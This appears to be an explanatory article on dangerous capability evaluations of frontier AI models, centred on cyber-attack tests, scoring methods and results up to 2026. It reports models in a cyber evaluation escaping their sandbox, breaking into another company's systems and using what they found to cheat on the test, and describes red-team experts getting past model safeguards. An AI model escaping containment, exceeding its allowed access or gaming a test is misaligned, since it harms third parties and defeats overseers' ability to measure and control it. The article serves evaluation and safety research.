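# Dangerous capability evaluations of frontier AI models and their use in international governance

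## What is a dangerous capability evaluation?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or guiding someone through making a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside specialists run others. Unlike on most AI benchmarks, a high score is a cause for concern, and may lead the developer to tighten security, restrict who can use the model, or withhold it.

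Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, proposes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that a capability is dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". Skill alone does not meet this criterion. A model may explain uranium enrichment very well, but it cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. Evaluators therefore tend to start with a harmful outcome, work out what someone would have to do to cause it, and build tests around the hard steps. For example, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, starts with threat scenarios and then uses "early warning evaluations" to measure how close a model has come to making them feasible.

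Most of this work concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The definition is loose. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) defines them as models that are close in capability to the best existing ones and also differ from them in scale, design or mix of abilities. Google's framework compares a model only with Google's other models. In both cases, the reasoning is that more capable models succeed at more tasks, including harmful ones that most people who try them fail at, and that researchers understand new models least.

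### Three questions about one test network

Suppose testers build a small computer network that resembles a company's, hide a string of text on its best-protected machine, and have a model try to retrieve it. What they learn depends almost entirely on how they set up the exercise.

A capability test measures what a model can do. To test whether it can break into a computer network, for example, testers explicitly tell it to do so, remove its refusals, give it good tools and plenty of time, and record how far it gets. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account that fits this kind of test well, under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at a task when it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on a particular occasion. A model's refusal to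 attack the network is not evidence about its competence, so scoring the refusal as zero capability is a mistake.

To find out what the model tends to do, the testers keep the same network but remove the instruction to attack. They might give the model a dull maintenance job that it could finish sooner by breaking into the protected machine, and watch whether it does. This is a propensity test, which Shevlane and colleagues call an alignment evaluation. It is harder to do well because testers can infer little from good behaviour in one setting about behaviour in another. Shevlane and colleagues give the example of a model that states it has no objection to being shut down, which is weak evidence of how it would act if it had a real opportunity to prevent the shutdown.

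Propensity measurement is also newer. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a formal model that generalizes a standard statistical model of ability and difficulty, and tests it on four propensities, including risk aversion and the tendency to give opinions beyond one's competence. Systems with similar capabilities but different propensities performed differently, in predictable ways. A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), adds more propensities and gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, rather than the single difficulty level a capability item needs, because a propensity can be too weak or too strong for the task.

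Finally, testers check whether the safeguards hold. They take the model as customers receive it, with its refusals, filters and monitoring in place, and an expert plays a criminal who wants help with the network. They measure how much effort the expert needs before the model complies. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes two such exercises, both on biological misuse, with systems released six months apart. An expert got past the earlier system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the later system's safeguards took more than 7 hours and a new method. By then the institute (AISI), a government body that has tested frontier models since November 2023, had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had examined. Some safeguard tests look for general weaknesses of this sort, while others check protection in one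 domain, for example whether a model withholds information useful for creating new pathogens (Frontier Model Forum, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*).

On the available evidence, none of these results predicts the others. AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with their resistance to attack and found almost no correlation (R² = 0.097). How well a model withstands misuse seems to depend mostly on how much work its developer has put into defending it. A capable model also may or may not be inclined to use its capabilities. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do, but it also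 revealed what they were inclined to do. CSIS points out that the incident involved both capability and misalignment.

Safeguard evaluation was not always a separate category. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues used only two categories, capability and alignment, and listed resistance to malicious users under alignment. Google now first assesses a model as if it had no safeguards, then assesses the risk that remains with them in place. This order makes sense because safeguards can fail, and anyone with a copy of the model can often remove them cheaply.

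### What the testers add to the model

A language model on its own only produces text. To attack a network, it needs a scaffold (or harness), which is software that passes its output to tools, returns the results, keeps a memory of earlier steps and lets it continue. A model that uses a scaffold to pursue a goal over many steps, without a person directing each one, is called an agent. Testers set a token budget, which caps how much text the agent may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the small units a model divides text into, and since each takes computing time to process, the budget serves as a measure of effort.

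Elicitation means adjusting all of this, and sometimes training the model further, to draw out the most it can do. When AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points, though the model itself had not changed. The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that a basic one needed. A capability score therefore describes a model together with its scaffold and budget, and a low score may only mean that the elicitation was weak.

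Evaluators also have to choose what counts as solving a task. In tests for the report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google gave its agent between 10 and 50 attempts at each cyber challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. AISI usually repeats each task ten times and often reports average success rates. Google's method shows whether an attacker who can keep retrying would ever succeed, while an average shows how often a single attempt would. The philosophical definition above includes the word "reliably", so it is closer to AISI's convention, but for some attacks an attacker needs only one success.

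A score is a reason to act when it is evidence about whether a model has reached a capability threshold. This is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capabilities at this level as ones that would pose "intolerable levels of risk in the absence of sufficient safeguards".

### The domains, and why cyber came first

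Developers and governments have settled on roughly the same list of dangers, though they divide it differently.

| Domain | Harm in view | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Theft, sabotage or espionage through computer networks | *Gemini 2.5*: an agent must get into a simulated server and retrieve hidden information |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Help for someone who wants to make or use such a weapon | AISI: a model writes a laboratory protocol, and graders score whether it is feasible |
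| Autonomy and loss of control | A model that copies itself or escapes oversight | AISI: an agent attempts simplified steps of self-replication, such as buying computing power |
| Automated AI research | AI progress too fast for institutions to manage | *Gemini 2.5*: an agent must speed up a training script without changing the model it produces |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Influence over beliefs and decisions on a large scale | Shevlane and colleagues: a model must lead an unaware person to say a chosen word |

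Cyber evaluations have become the leading example, partly because their results are easy to check. A program can confirm within seconds that an agent has found a hidden string, without an expert's opinion. Biology has no comparably simple check. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) states that tests of a model's knowledge are often "highly uncertain proxies for actual harm", because laboratory work depends on practical skill that questionnaires can't measure. To test whether a model helps with that work, researchers have to put people in a real laboratory, some with a model and some without, which is slow and expensive.

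Cyber skills are quick to improve as well as easy to test, because developers train models by rewarding success, and this works best where success is simple to verify. CSIS says cyber threats arrived sooner than others for this reason and because cyber attacks take place entirely on computers. By contrast, after a model designs a pathogen, someone still has to do physical work.

Cyber skills are also dual-use, because defenders need them as much as attackers do. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. Developers therefore have commercial reasons to improve the skills that worry them, and a government can use test results both to judge the danger and to plan its defences.

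Lastly, testers can build a realistic target out of virtual machines and attack it without hurting anyone, as long as the target stays isolated. The Hugging Face incident showed that a capable enough agent may defeat that isolation.

### Helping an attacker and attacking alone

An AI model could contribute to a cyber attack in two ways. It might conduct the attack by itself, or it might help a human attacker work faster, spend less or attempt something more ambitious, an effect known as uplift. Google had separate thresholds for the two in 2025, and the *Gemini 2.5* report explains why a single test could not serve both. Poor results on Google's older hacking challenges were enough to rule out a fully automated attack but not uplift, because the model might still speed up parts of an attack that the challenges left out.

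Uplift also depends on who is being helped. CSIS compares an actor's existing money, skill and equipment to rungs already in place on a ladder. A model can add rungs, and its uplift depends on whether those rungs were missing. A novice and a state intelligence service may therefore gain quite different things from the same model. Outside testers of Gemini 2.5 also distinguished between help that improves an attack and help that automates its repetitive parts, which lets the attacker mount more attacks.

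For Gemini 3 Pro, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyber attacks of the past 15 years and broke each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attackers' final actions. One or two specialists per case estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of it AI might foreseeably automate. Google then used these estimates to interpret its test results. This is a sensible way to connect test scores to attacks, but it relies on expert guesses about a small number of unusual cases.

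### Origins

Developers were already testing for some dangerous capabilities when "Model evaluation for extreme risks" was published in May 2023. ARC Evals, then a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could spread and sustain themselves without human help, and OpenAI had tested GPT-4 on cyber operations and on buying certain chemicals. The paper, by Shevlane and 20 colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, added a list of nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber offence to self-proliferation, and argued that test results should inform decisions about training, deployment, security and disclosure. It defined extreme risks as those that could cause damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars.

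They also proposed, as a cautious rule of thumb, that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe. Shevlane and colleagues warned that models sometimes have abilities nobody has discovered, and that developers might release risky models because they trusted reassuring results too much. They also acknowledged that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could lead to actual proliferation, a possibility that seems less remote after July 2026.

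In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a suite of dangerous capability tests. The cybersecurity part used capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained exercises that an agent solves by finding a hidden string. The tasks came in three tiers: an easy public set at the level of a college student, a medium set written in-house, and a hard set from the training company Hack The Box.

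By mid-2025, according to *Gemini 2.5*, the suite's easy and medium sets had become too easy to show differences between Google's models, while the Hack The Box tasks were still too hard to be informative. Google added a benchmark of 48 challenges on particular skills, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the 12 hard ones. In November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of them, and Google retired the 2024 cyber tests. Other developers' models have since gone further. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos had become the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used set of hacking exercises. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network.

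### From a test to a rule

Gemini 3 Pro also shows how test results lead to a decision. Google tested the model on its set of hard cyber challenges. The model solved 11 of the 12 challenges in the original version, but none of the 13 in a newer, harder version end to end. The scores alone did not settle how risky the model was. Google concluded that it had passed an alert threshold, which is set somewhat below the capability threshold as an early warning, but had not reached the capability threshold for cyber uplift. Google released the model and kept protective measures in place, under its own framework, which treats a model that reaches none of the capability thresholds as acceptable to deploy.

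People may disagree at any point along this chain, but they have the most room to disagree about the judgement of risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In August 2026, OpenAI used expert assessments as well as test results to conclude that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model. That was a judgement about uncertainty, and a company with the same scores and a greater tolerance for risk could have reached a different one. Because judgements can differ in this way, it matters that the rule sets in advance which judgements must lead to which decisions. How tightly the rule binds a developer depends on whether the developer wrote it alone, promised it to governments at a summit, or has to obey it as law.

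## How is a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks tested?

Evaluators use five main formats: written questions, capture-the-flag tasks, known vulnerabilities in real software, simulated networks, and searches for vulnerabilities that nobody has reported. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow, and an exploit is the input or program that takes advantage of it. Formats that more closely resemble a real attack cost more to build, are harder to repeat, and make it harder to compare models.

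### Written questions and hidden flags

The easiest test to run is a multiple-choice exam. The model answers security questions without access to a computer, and its score is the share it gets right. Evaluators can generate such questions in bulk, but Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* that it is hard to write questions that reflect what attackers do and that a model cannot answer from memory. In some benchmarks, the model writes free-text answers and a second model grades them. Both formats measure knowledge but not whether the model could act on it, for instance by noticing that a command has failed and trying something else.

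In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to take actions to find a hidden flag. Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave their agent a goal, a description of the target and a tool for running commands. The agent could run up to 30 commands, and it succeeded if the flag appeared in a command, in the command's output or in the model's own text. Because only the flag counts, the agent can succeed by a route that the task's designer never thought of. But an agent that finds the vulnerability and then mistypes a command scores zero, just like one that finds nothing. Errors in command syntax were one of the two main kinds of failure in these tests.

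AISI has a large set of these exercises, called the narrow cyber suite. They cover skills such as attacking websites and reverse engineering, which means working out how a program functions without its source code. AISI sorts the tasks into four levels: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It equates the apprentice level with less than a year of experience and the expert level with ten years or more. When AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, it gave the model five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt at the two lower levels and up to 50 million at the two upper ones. According to the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, the institute chose automated tests early on, partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release.

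Capture-the-flag tasks leave out most of the work of choosing a target. A company may have hundreds or thousands of machines, and an attacker has to find out which ones are worth attacking. The typical task presents a single machine, and the agent can assume there is a way in. For this reason, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, use capture-the-flag tasks only to assess uplift, and longer attacks to assess autonomy. They reason that each task corresponds to a skill a human attacker might want help with. That is plausible, but no human takes part in the test, so it cannot measure uplift directly.

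### Known vulnerabilities in real software

Evaluators can make a test more realistic by using real software. In a reproduction task, the agent receives a program's code, which may run to millions of lines, and often some information about a flaw that the maintainers have fixed. The agent has to write an input that triggers the flaw, and a script checks whether it does. In an exploitation task, the agent has to go further and use the flaw to gain access or control.

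*BountyBench* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers 25 real systems and sets three types of task: detecting a vulnerability, exploiting it and patching it. Each of its 40 cases comes from a bug bounty, a reward that an organisation pays to whoever reports a flaw. The rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485, so evaluators can express a model's performance in dollars as well as in tasks solved. The dollar values give some idea of how serious the flaws are, but they may differ greatly from the damage an attack would do.

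*PACEbench* (2025) begins with 17 challenges, each with one known vulnerability on one machine. They come from practice platforms where many human experts have attempted them, which gives an independent measure of difficulty. The benchmark then adds three more complex kinds of scenario. In the first, some machines are vulnerable and others are secure, and the agent is not told how many are vulnerable. In the second, the agent must take over one machine to reach the next. The third adds defences. In February 2026 the Shanghai researchers expanded the benchmark to 32 environments across all four kinds of scenario.

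The answers in this format are public, so a model may have read about the flaw, its fix or a working exploit during training. A success can therefore reflect memory as much as skill. The format also does not test whether a model could have found the flaw before anyone else did, which would matter most to an attacker.

### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach a goal. The agent receives a starting position, a set of tools and an objective. It fully succeeds if it reaches the objective, but evaluators usually also record how far it got, since a long attack can fail at any step.

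In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the agent has to extract sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company. The attack takes 32 steps, which AISI groups into nine milestones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs in which each model had five attempts, a simple scaffold, a standard set of security tools and up to 100 million tokens. The scaffold condensed earlier work so the agent could continue for longer than its memory would otherwise allow. AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Models completed the 32-step range before any completed the 7-step one, so the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty.

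AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes both ranges as small, undefended networks to which the attacker has already gained access. They therefore don't test whether a model can break into a network or overcome its defences. AISI plans to add active defences, and RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends that evaluators in general do so.

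The same performance on a range can look weak or strong depending on how it is scored. *RangeFactory* (2026), a system for building ranges, uses several measures. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a range with five objectives in a fixed order. Eight attempts reach the first objective, six the second, three the third, and one the fourth and fifth. The end-to-end success rate is 10%, but the average share of objectives completed, called chain progress, is 38%. An evaluator can also measure the success rate of a single step. Of the six attempts that reached the second objective, half reached the third. The others may have failed because the third step is hard in itself, or because the agent lost track of what it had learned earlier. To find out which, the evaluator would have to start new attempts from the second objective.

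*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Fudan University, provides cyber ranges that anyone can download. One track has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications and tests whether an agent can break in from outside. The other has eight company-like networks with 156 machines and tests whether an agent that already has a foothold can extend its control. Some of these networks contain antivirus-like defences or honeypots, which are decoys that expose intruders. A separate program checks each claimed success against evidence from the target.

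The tests also vary in how much information the agent gets. At the lowest level, it gets only an address. At the next, it learns which web pages are vulnerable or how the network is laid out, and at the highest it also learns what kind of flaw to look for. With more concrete hints, the best system's success rate on the web track rose from 16.1% to 33.0%, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in finding the flaws. The two tracks are scored separately, so good results on both would not prove that an agent could complete a single attack starting from the outside.

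An artificial network may still contain puzzles that no real attacker would meet. To avoid this, Irregular, a company that tests models for developers and governments, bases its *CyScenarioBench* on real incidents. It identifies the decisions that the attackers faced, arranges them in a tree of possible routes, and builds a new network, which no model can have seen, around that tree. To account for differences in difficulty between steps, Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a scheme that rates a scenario on six abilities, including reconnaissance, planning and staying undetected, and combines the ratings of its steps into an overall difficulty rating.

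### Searching real software for unknown flaws

Finding a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, is strong evidence of ability because there is no published answer for the model to have memorized. But a list of such finds is hard to use as a measurement, because the results depend on which program the model examined, what tools it had and luck. Once the maintainers publish a flaw, it is no longer a fair test for later models. Some flaws are also useless to an attacker, for instance because a normal installation of the program never runs the faulty code.

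With *FrontierCyber*, Irregular tries to turn this kind of search into a repeatable test. Each challenge specifies an environment, such as a current phone, a router, a database or a web service; an objective, such as reading a protected file; and a configuration, meaning the access, tools, information and budget the agent starts with. Where possible, the system keeps its normal defences. Irregular does not plant a flaw or suggest a route. As before, the agent succeeds by recovering a hidden string, which it can reach only by achieving the objective.

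The agent can also earn partial credit. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to find out which other apps are installed. Irregular puts an app with a distinctive name on the phone, and if that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the objective. Experts review these cases with help from a grading model, while full solutions must be proven automatically.

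Nobody knows the solution to a challenge in advance, so nobody knows how hard it is. Irregular predicts the difficulty from features such as how closely others have already examined the code and how strong its defences are, and sorts the challenges into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite. It defines a model's capability as the highest difficulty the model can reach, so the results depend on these predictions. The predictions have not held up well so far. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used 226 challenges, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy ones, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. GPT-6 Astra did best on the Easy challenges, but it also did better on the Hard ones than on the Medium ones. Only the Elite challenges were clearly harder than the rest, as neither model solved any of them. Irregular advises reading results across the whole suite, which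 seems wise, and it adjusts its difficulty estimates after the runs.

A test's configuration can change what a success means. GPT-6 Astra found a flaw in a common browser and used it to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally isolates web content from the rest of the computer. With the sandbox on, the model would have needed a second flaw. Some challenges also use old versions of software with known vulnerabilities, so solving a challenge does not always mean that the model found a previously unknown vulnerability (a zero-day).

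Comparing models over time is also difficult. A challenge may become harder within months as software companies fix flaws, or easier as researchers publish them. Irregular therefore freezes the suite in dated snapshots and insists that evaluators compare models only on the same snapshot and at the same time. Evaluators cannot, for example, measure progress by comparing a new model's September results with an old model's June results.

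### Where AI would make an attack cheaper

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, said in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (July 2026) that new benchmarks should measure how much effort or cost an attack requires. Rodriguez and colleagues had built their 2025 framework around this idea. They argued that a score on its own gives defenders little to act on. If a model does well at reverse engineering, for example, it is unclear whether a company should buy new protection, change how it responds to incidents, or do nothing. In their view, the main danger is that AI makes a previously expensive part of an attack cheap, and evaluators should look for that part.

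Their method has four stages. First, they collect typical attacks, drawing on public records of cyber incidents and on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in attacks, which Google's threat intelligence team had catalogued. Second, they divide each attack into a standard sequence of seven steps: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and the attacker's final actions. They assess how much time, labour and knowledge each step requires, and how easily an attacker could repeat it against many targets. A step that holds attackers up is a bottleneck. Third, they build tests for the bottlenecks that AI seems most likely to relieve. Finally, they combine the results into a score for how much the model would reduce the time, labour and knowledge that attacks require.

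Two models with the same average score could pose very different risks if only one of them speeds up the bottleneck. In a hypothetical attack, one step takes 90 days and all the others together take 10. A model that halves the time for the other steps shortens the attack from 100 days to 95, while one that halves the long step shortens it to 55.

Rodriguez and colleagues wrote 50 new challenges on this basis. In some, the agent attacks a single target. In others, it must complete a task without setting off monitoring software, or pursue a goal across a simulated network. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which succeeded in 16% of its attempts overall. It solved 40% of the challenges on operational security, which mostly means avoiding detection, but only 6.25% of those on exploiting vulnerabilities. They concluded that other evaluators, who concentrate on exploitation, had neglected evasion.

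The framework aims to assess how much time or money a model saves an attacker, which is more useful than counting solved tasks, but the published tests do this only in part. Rodriguez and colleagues propose to measure these savings directly, for example by comparing how long a step takes with and without the model. They report success rates instead, and converting a 40% success rate into a saving in time or money requires judgement. Google's later cost estimates for Gemini 3 Pro also relied on judgement.

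### The time horizon

Time is the cost that evaluators have found easiest to put on a common scale. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. They work at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. They paid skilled professionals to do software tasks against the clock, had AI agents attempt the same tasks about eight times each, and recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. For each model they then fitted a curve to the results:

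success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. Each doubling of t multiplies the odds of success by exp(−β).

Take an imaginary model with h = 10 hours and β = 0.6. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log₂ h − log₂ t) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, which is the number of times the task has to halve in length. Since 2 to the power of 2.31 is about 5, the 80% horizon is 10 hours divided by 5, or about 2 hours. The rest of the curve follows in the same way:

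| Human time for the task | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 95% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

(METR writes the formula with natural logarithms, in which case the same curve has a β of about 0.87.)

The example is close to what Kwa and colleagues found for real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. A model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would therefore fail about a fifth of the time on tasks of about 2 hours. These hours measure how long the tasks take humans, and the model itself may take much less time.

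Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, applied the method to hacking tasks, using estimates instead of measured human times. AISI later applied it to its own narrow suite. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks, asked experts to estimate the rest, and reports mainly 80% horizons. Its 80% horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 16 minutes, which means that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the model should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in AISI's suite.

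### Where the assumptions break

The formula treats human time as a measure of how hard a task is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 models. METR had assumed that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, whereas they estimated the relationship from the data. The resulting curve was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means that a half-hour task in this suite is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. A model whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons have grown tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that equal steps on METR's chart need not represent equal gains in ability, but they do not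 dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

The shape of the curve is also a problem, because it implies that a strong model almost never fails a very short task. Real models occasionally do, and accommodating those failures makes the fitted curve too shallow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the horizon fell to 9 hours, even though the model's record was now better. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a curve in which the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length. For the imaginary model above, a half-life of 10 hours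 would give an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours instead of 2.

Measurements of how long tasks take people are also uncertain. METR found that 80% of individual timings fell within about a factor of three of a task's "true" length, and 80% of expert estimates fell within a factor of four. The choice of people to time matters at least as much. On some of METR's programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The same model could have a horizon of many hours based on the contractors' times and less than an hour based on the staff's.

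METR considers task selection the largest source of uncertainty in the horizon, often a factor of two in either direction. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. A program must also be able to score every task, and Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those where the environment changes while the model works.

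These problems are worst for the strongest models, because there are few long tasks on which to test them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. In AISI's cyber suite, the longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens partly for this reason. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. However, the limit understates what models can do, as AISI's work with Irregular showed in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

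## How capable have frontier models proved in cyber tests?

In late 2023, the best models failed more than nine in ten attempts at AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. By December 2026, two OpenAI models had taken control of a simulated company network that AISI had tried to secure, succeeding in every run that finished. The results in between come from different tests with different budgets, and some rest on only ten attempts. They leave little doubt that models have improved a great deal, but they are much less reliable for measuring the size of any single improvement.

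### Single tasks and human contests

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests on more than 30 systems. In late 2023, models succeeded in under 9% of attempts at apprentice-level cyber tasks. Two years later, the best models averaged 50%. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task. The length of tasks that models could complete half the time grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025.

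Longer attacks were still mostly too hard for models. AISI tested models on the first three of nine flags in one of its cyber ranges. It presented each flag separately, so a model could attempt the third without finding the first two. Models increasingly found the easiest of the three, but success rates on the other two stayed low.

GPT-5, an OpenAI model of the same period, looked stronger in competition with people. In *GPT-5 at CTFs*, Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025) entered it in three live capture-the-flag contests, where it placed 25th of 368 teams, 49th of 474 and 43rd of 518. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so the model could not have memorised the answers. In the first contest, one of the hardest of the year, it finished between the teams then ranked third and seventh in the world. It solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes. Only 32 teams solved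 that challenge, with a median time of almost six hours, although the fastest took 25 minutes. The human times are measured from when the organisers published the challenge, so they include time the teams spent on other things.

However, people helped GPT-5 compete. They pasted the challenges into ChatGPT or gave them to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and showed ChatGPT the error message when its solution was wrong. Reworr and colleagues say that GPT-5 outperformed 93% of human experts in the first contest. That claim seems too strong, because the 368 teams include every team that solved at least one challenge, and some may have been far from expert. The researchers also acknowledge that AI systems still needed human guidance to combine single exploits into a complete attack.

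### The first completed ranges

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved at a particular point in its training. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower", the attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. An earlier account by gentic.news gives 2 of 10, but the difference hardly matters in so small a sample.

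Success on single tasks had risen just as sharply. On AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, gentic.news reports success rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for the older GPT-5.4. Some of the improvement since 2025 may come from larger token budgets. Even so, tasks that almost every model had failed a year earlier were approaching saturation, the point at which the best models score too well for a test to distinguish between them. RAND also concluded from its own tests that capture-the-flag tasks may be approaching that point.

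### What ten attempts can show

It is tempting to conclude that Mythos became twice as good at "The Last Ones" between April and May. But a model with a fixed chance of success will do better in some sets of ten attempts than in others, just as a fair coin does not always land heads five times in ten. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. The Wilson interval, which suits small samples, is:

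(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, p is 0.3 and z²/n is 0.384. The middle of the interval is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384, or about 36%, and the margin on either side is about 25 percentage points. The underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 60%. For 6 successes in 10, the interval is 31% to 83%.

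These intervals overlap a good deal. The two versions of Mythos had 9 successes in 20 attempts between them. If they were equally good, luck alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as 3 and 6 about 37% of the time. The result is consistent with the newer version being better, but it is weak evidence for it. AISI would need about 40 attempts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

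The first success on a range is easier to interpret, because a single completed attack proves that the model can do it at least sometimes. The newer version's three successes on "Cooling Tower" are therefore better evidence of progress than its three additional successes on "The Last Ones".

All of these intervals also apply to only one cyber range. Running the same attack a hundred times would give a precise estimate of how often a model completes it, but would not show how the model would do on a different network.

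### From eight months to under five

A suite of many tasks partly avoids that problem, and AISI has used its narrow cyber suite to estimate how fast models are improving. The Trends Report estimated that the length of task models could complete doubled about every eight months. AISI called this an upper bound on the doubling time, so progress may have been faster. By February 2026, with newer models included, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months.

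A time horizon that doubles every eight months grows about 2.8-fold in a year and 8-fold in two years. If it doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 5.9-fold in a year and about 34-fold in two.

The Trends Report used the length of task at which models succeed half the time, whereas AISI now mainly reports the length at which they succeed 80% of the time. This change should not affect the doubling time much. If success rates fall equally steeply with task length for every model, the higher threshold shortens every model's horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged. The new models are a likelier explanation. The strongest models released since February have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

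AISI cannot say how much faster, because without a tight token limit the latest models succeed at nearly everything in its suite. When progress is faster, a suite becomes too easy sooner. A one-hour horizon would reach 12 hours, the length of AISI's longest task, in 29 months if it doubled every eight months, but in 17 months if it doubled every 4.7 months.

### GPT-6 Astra against real software

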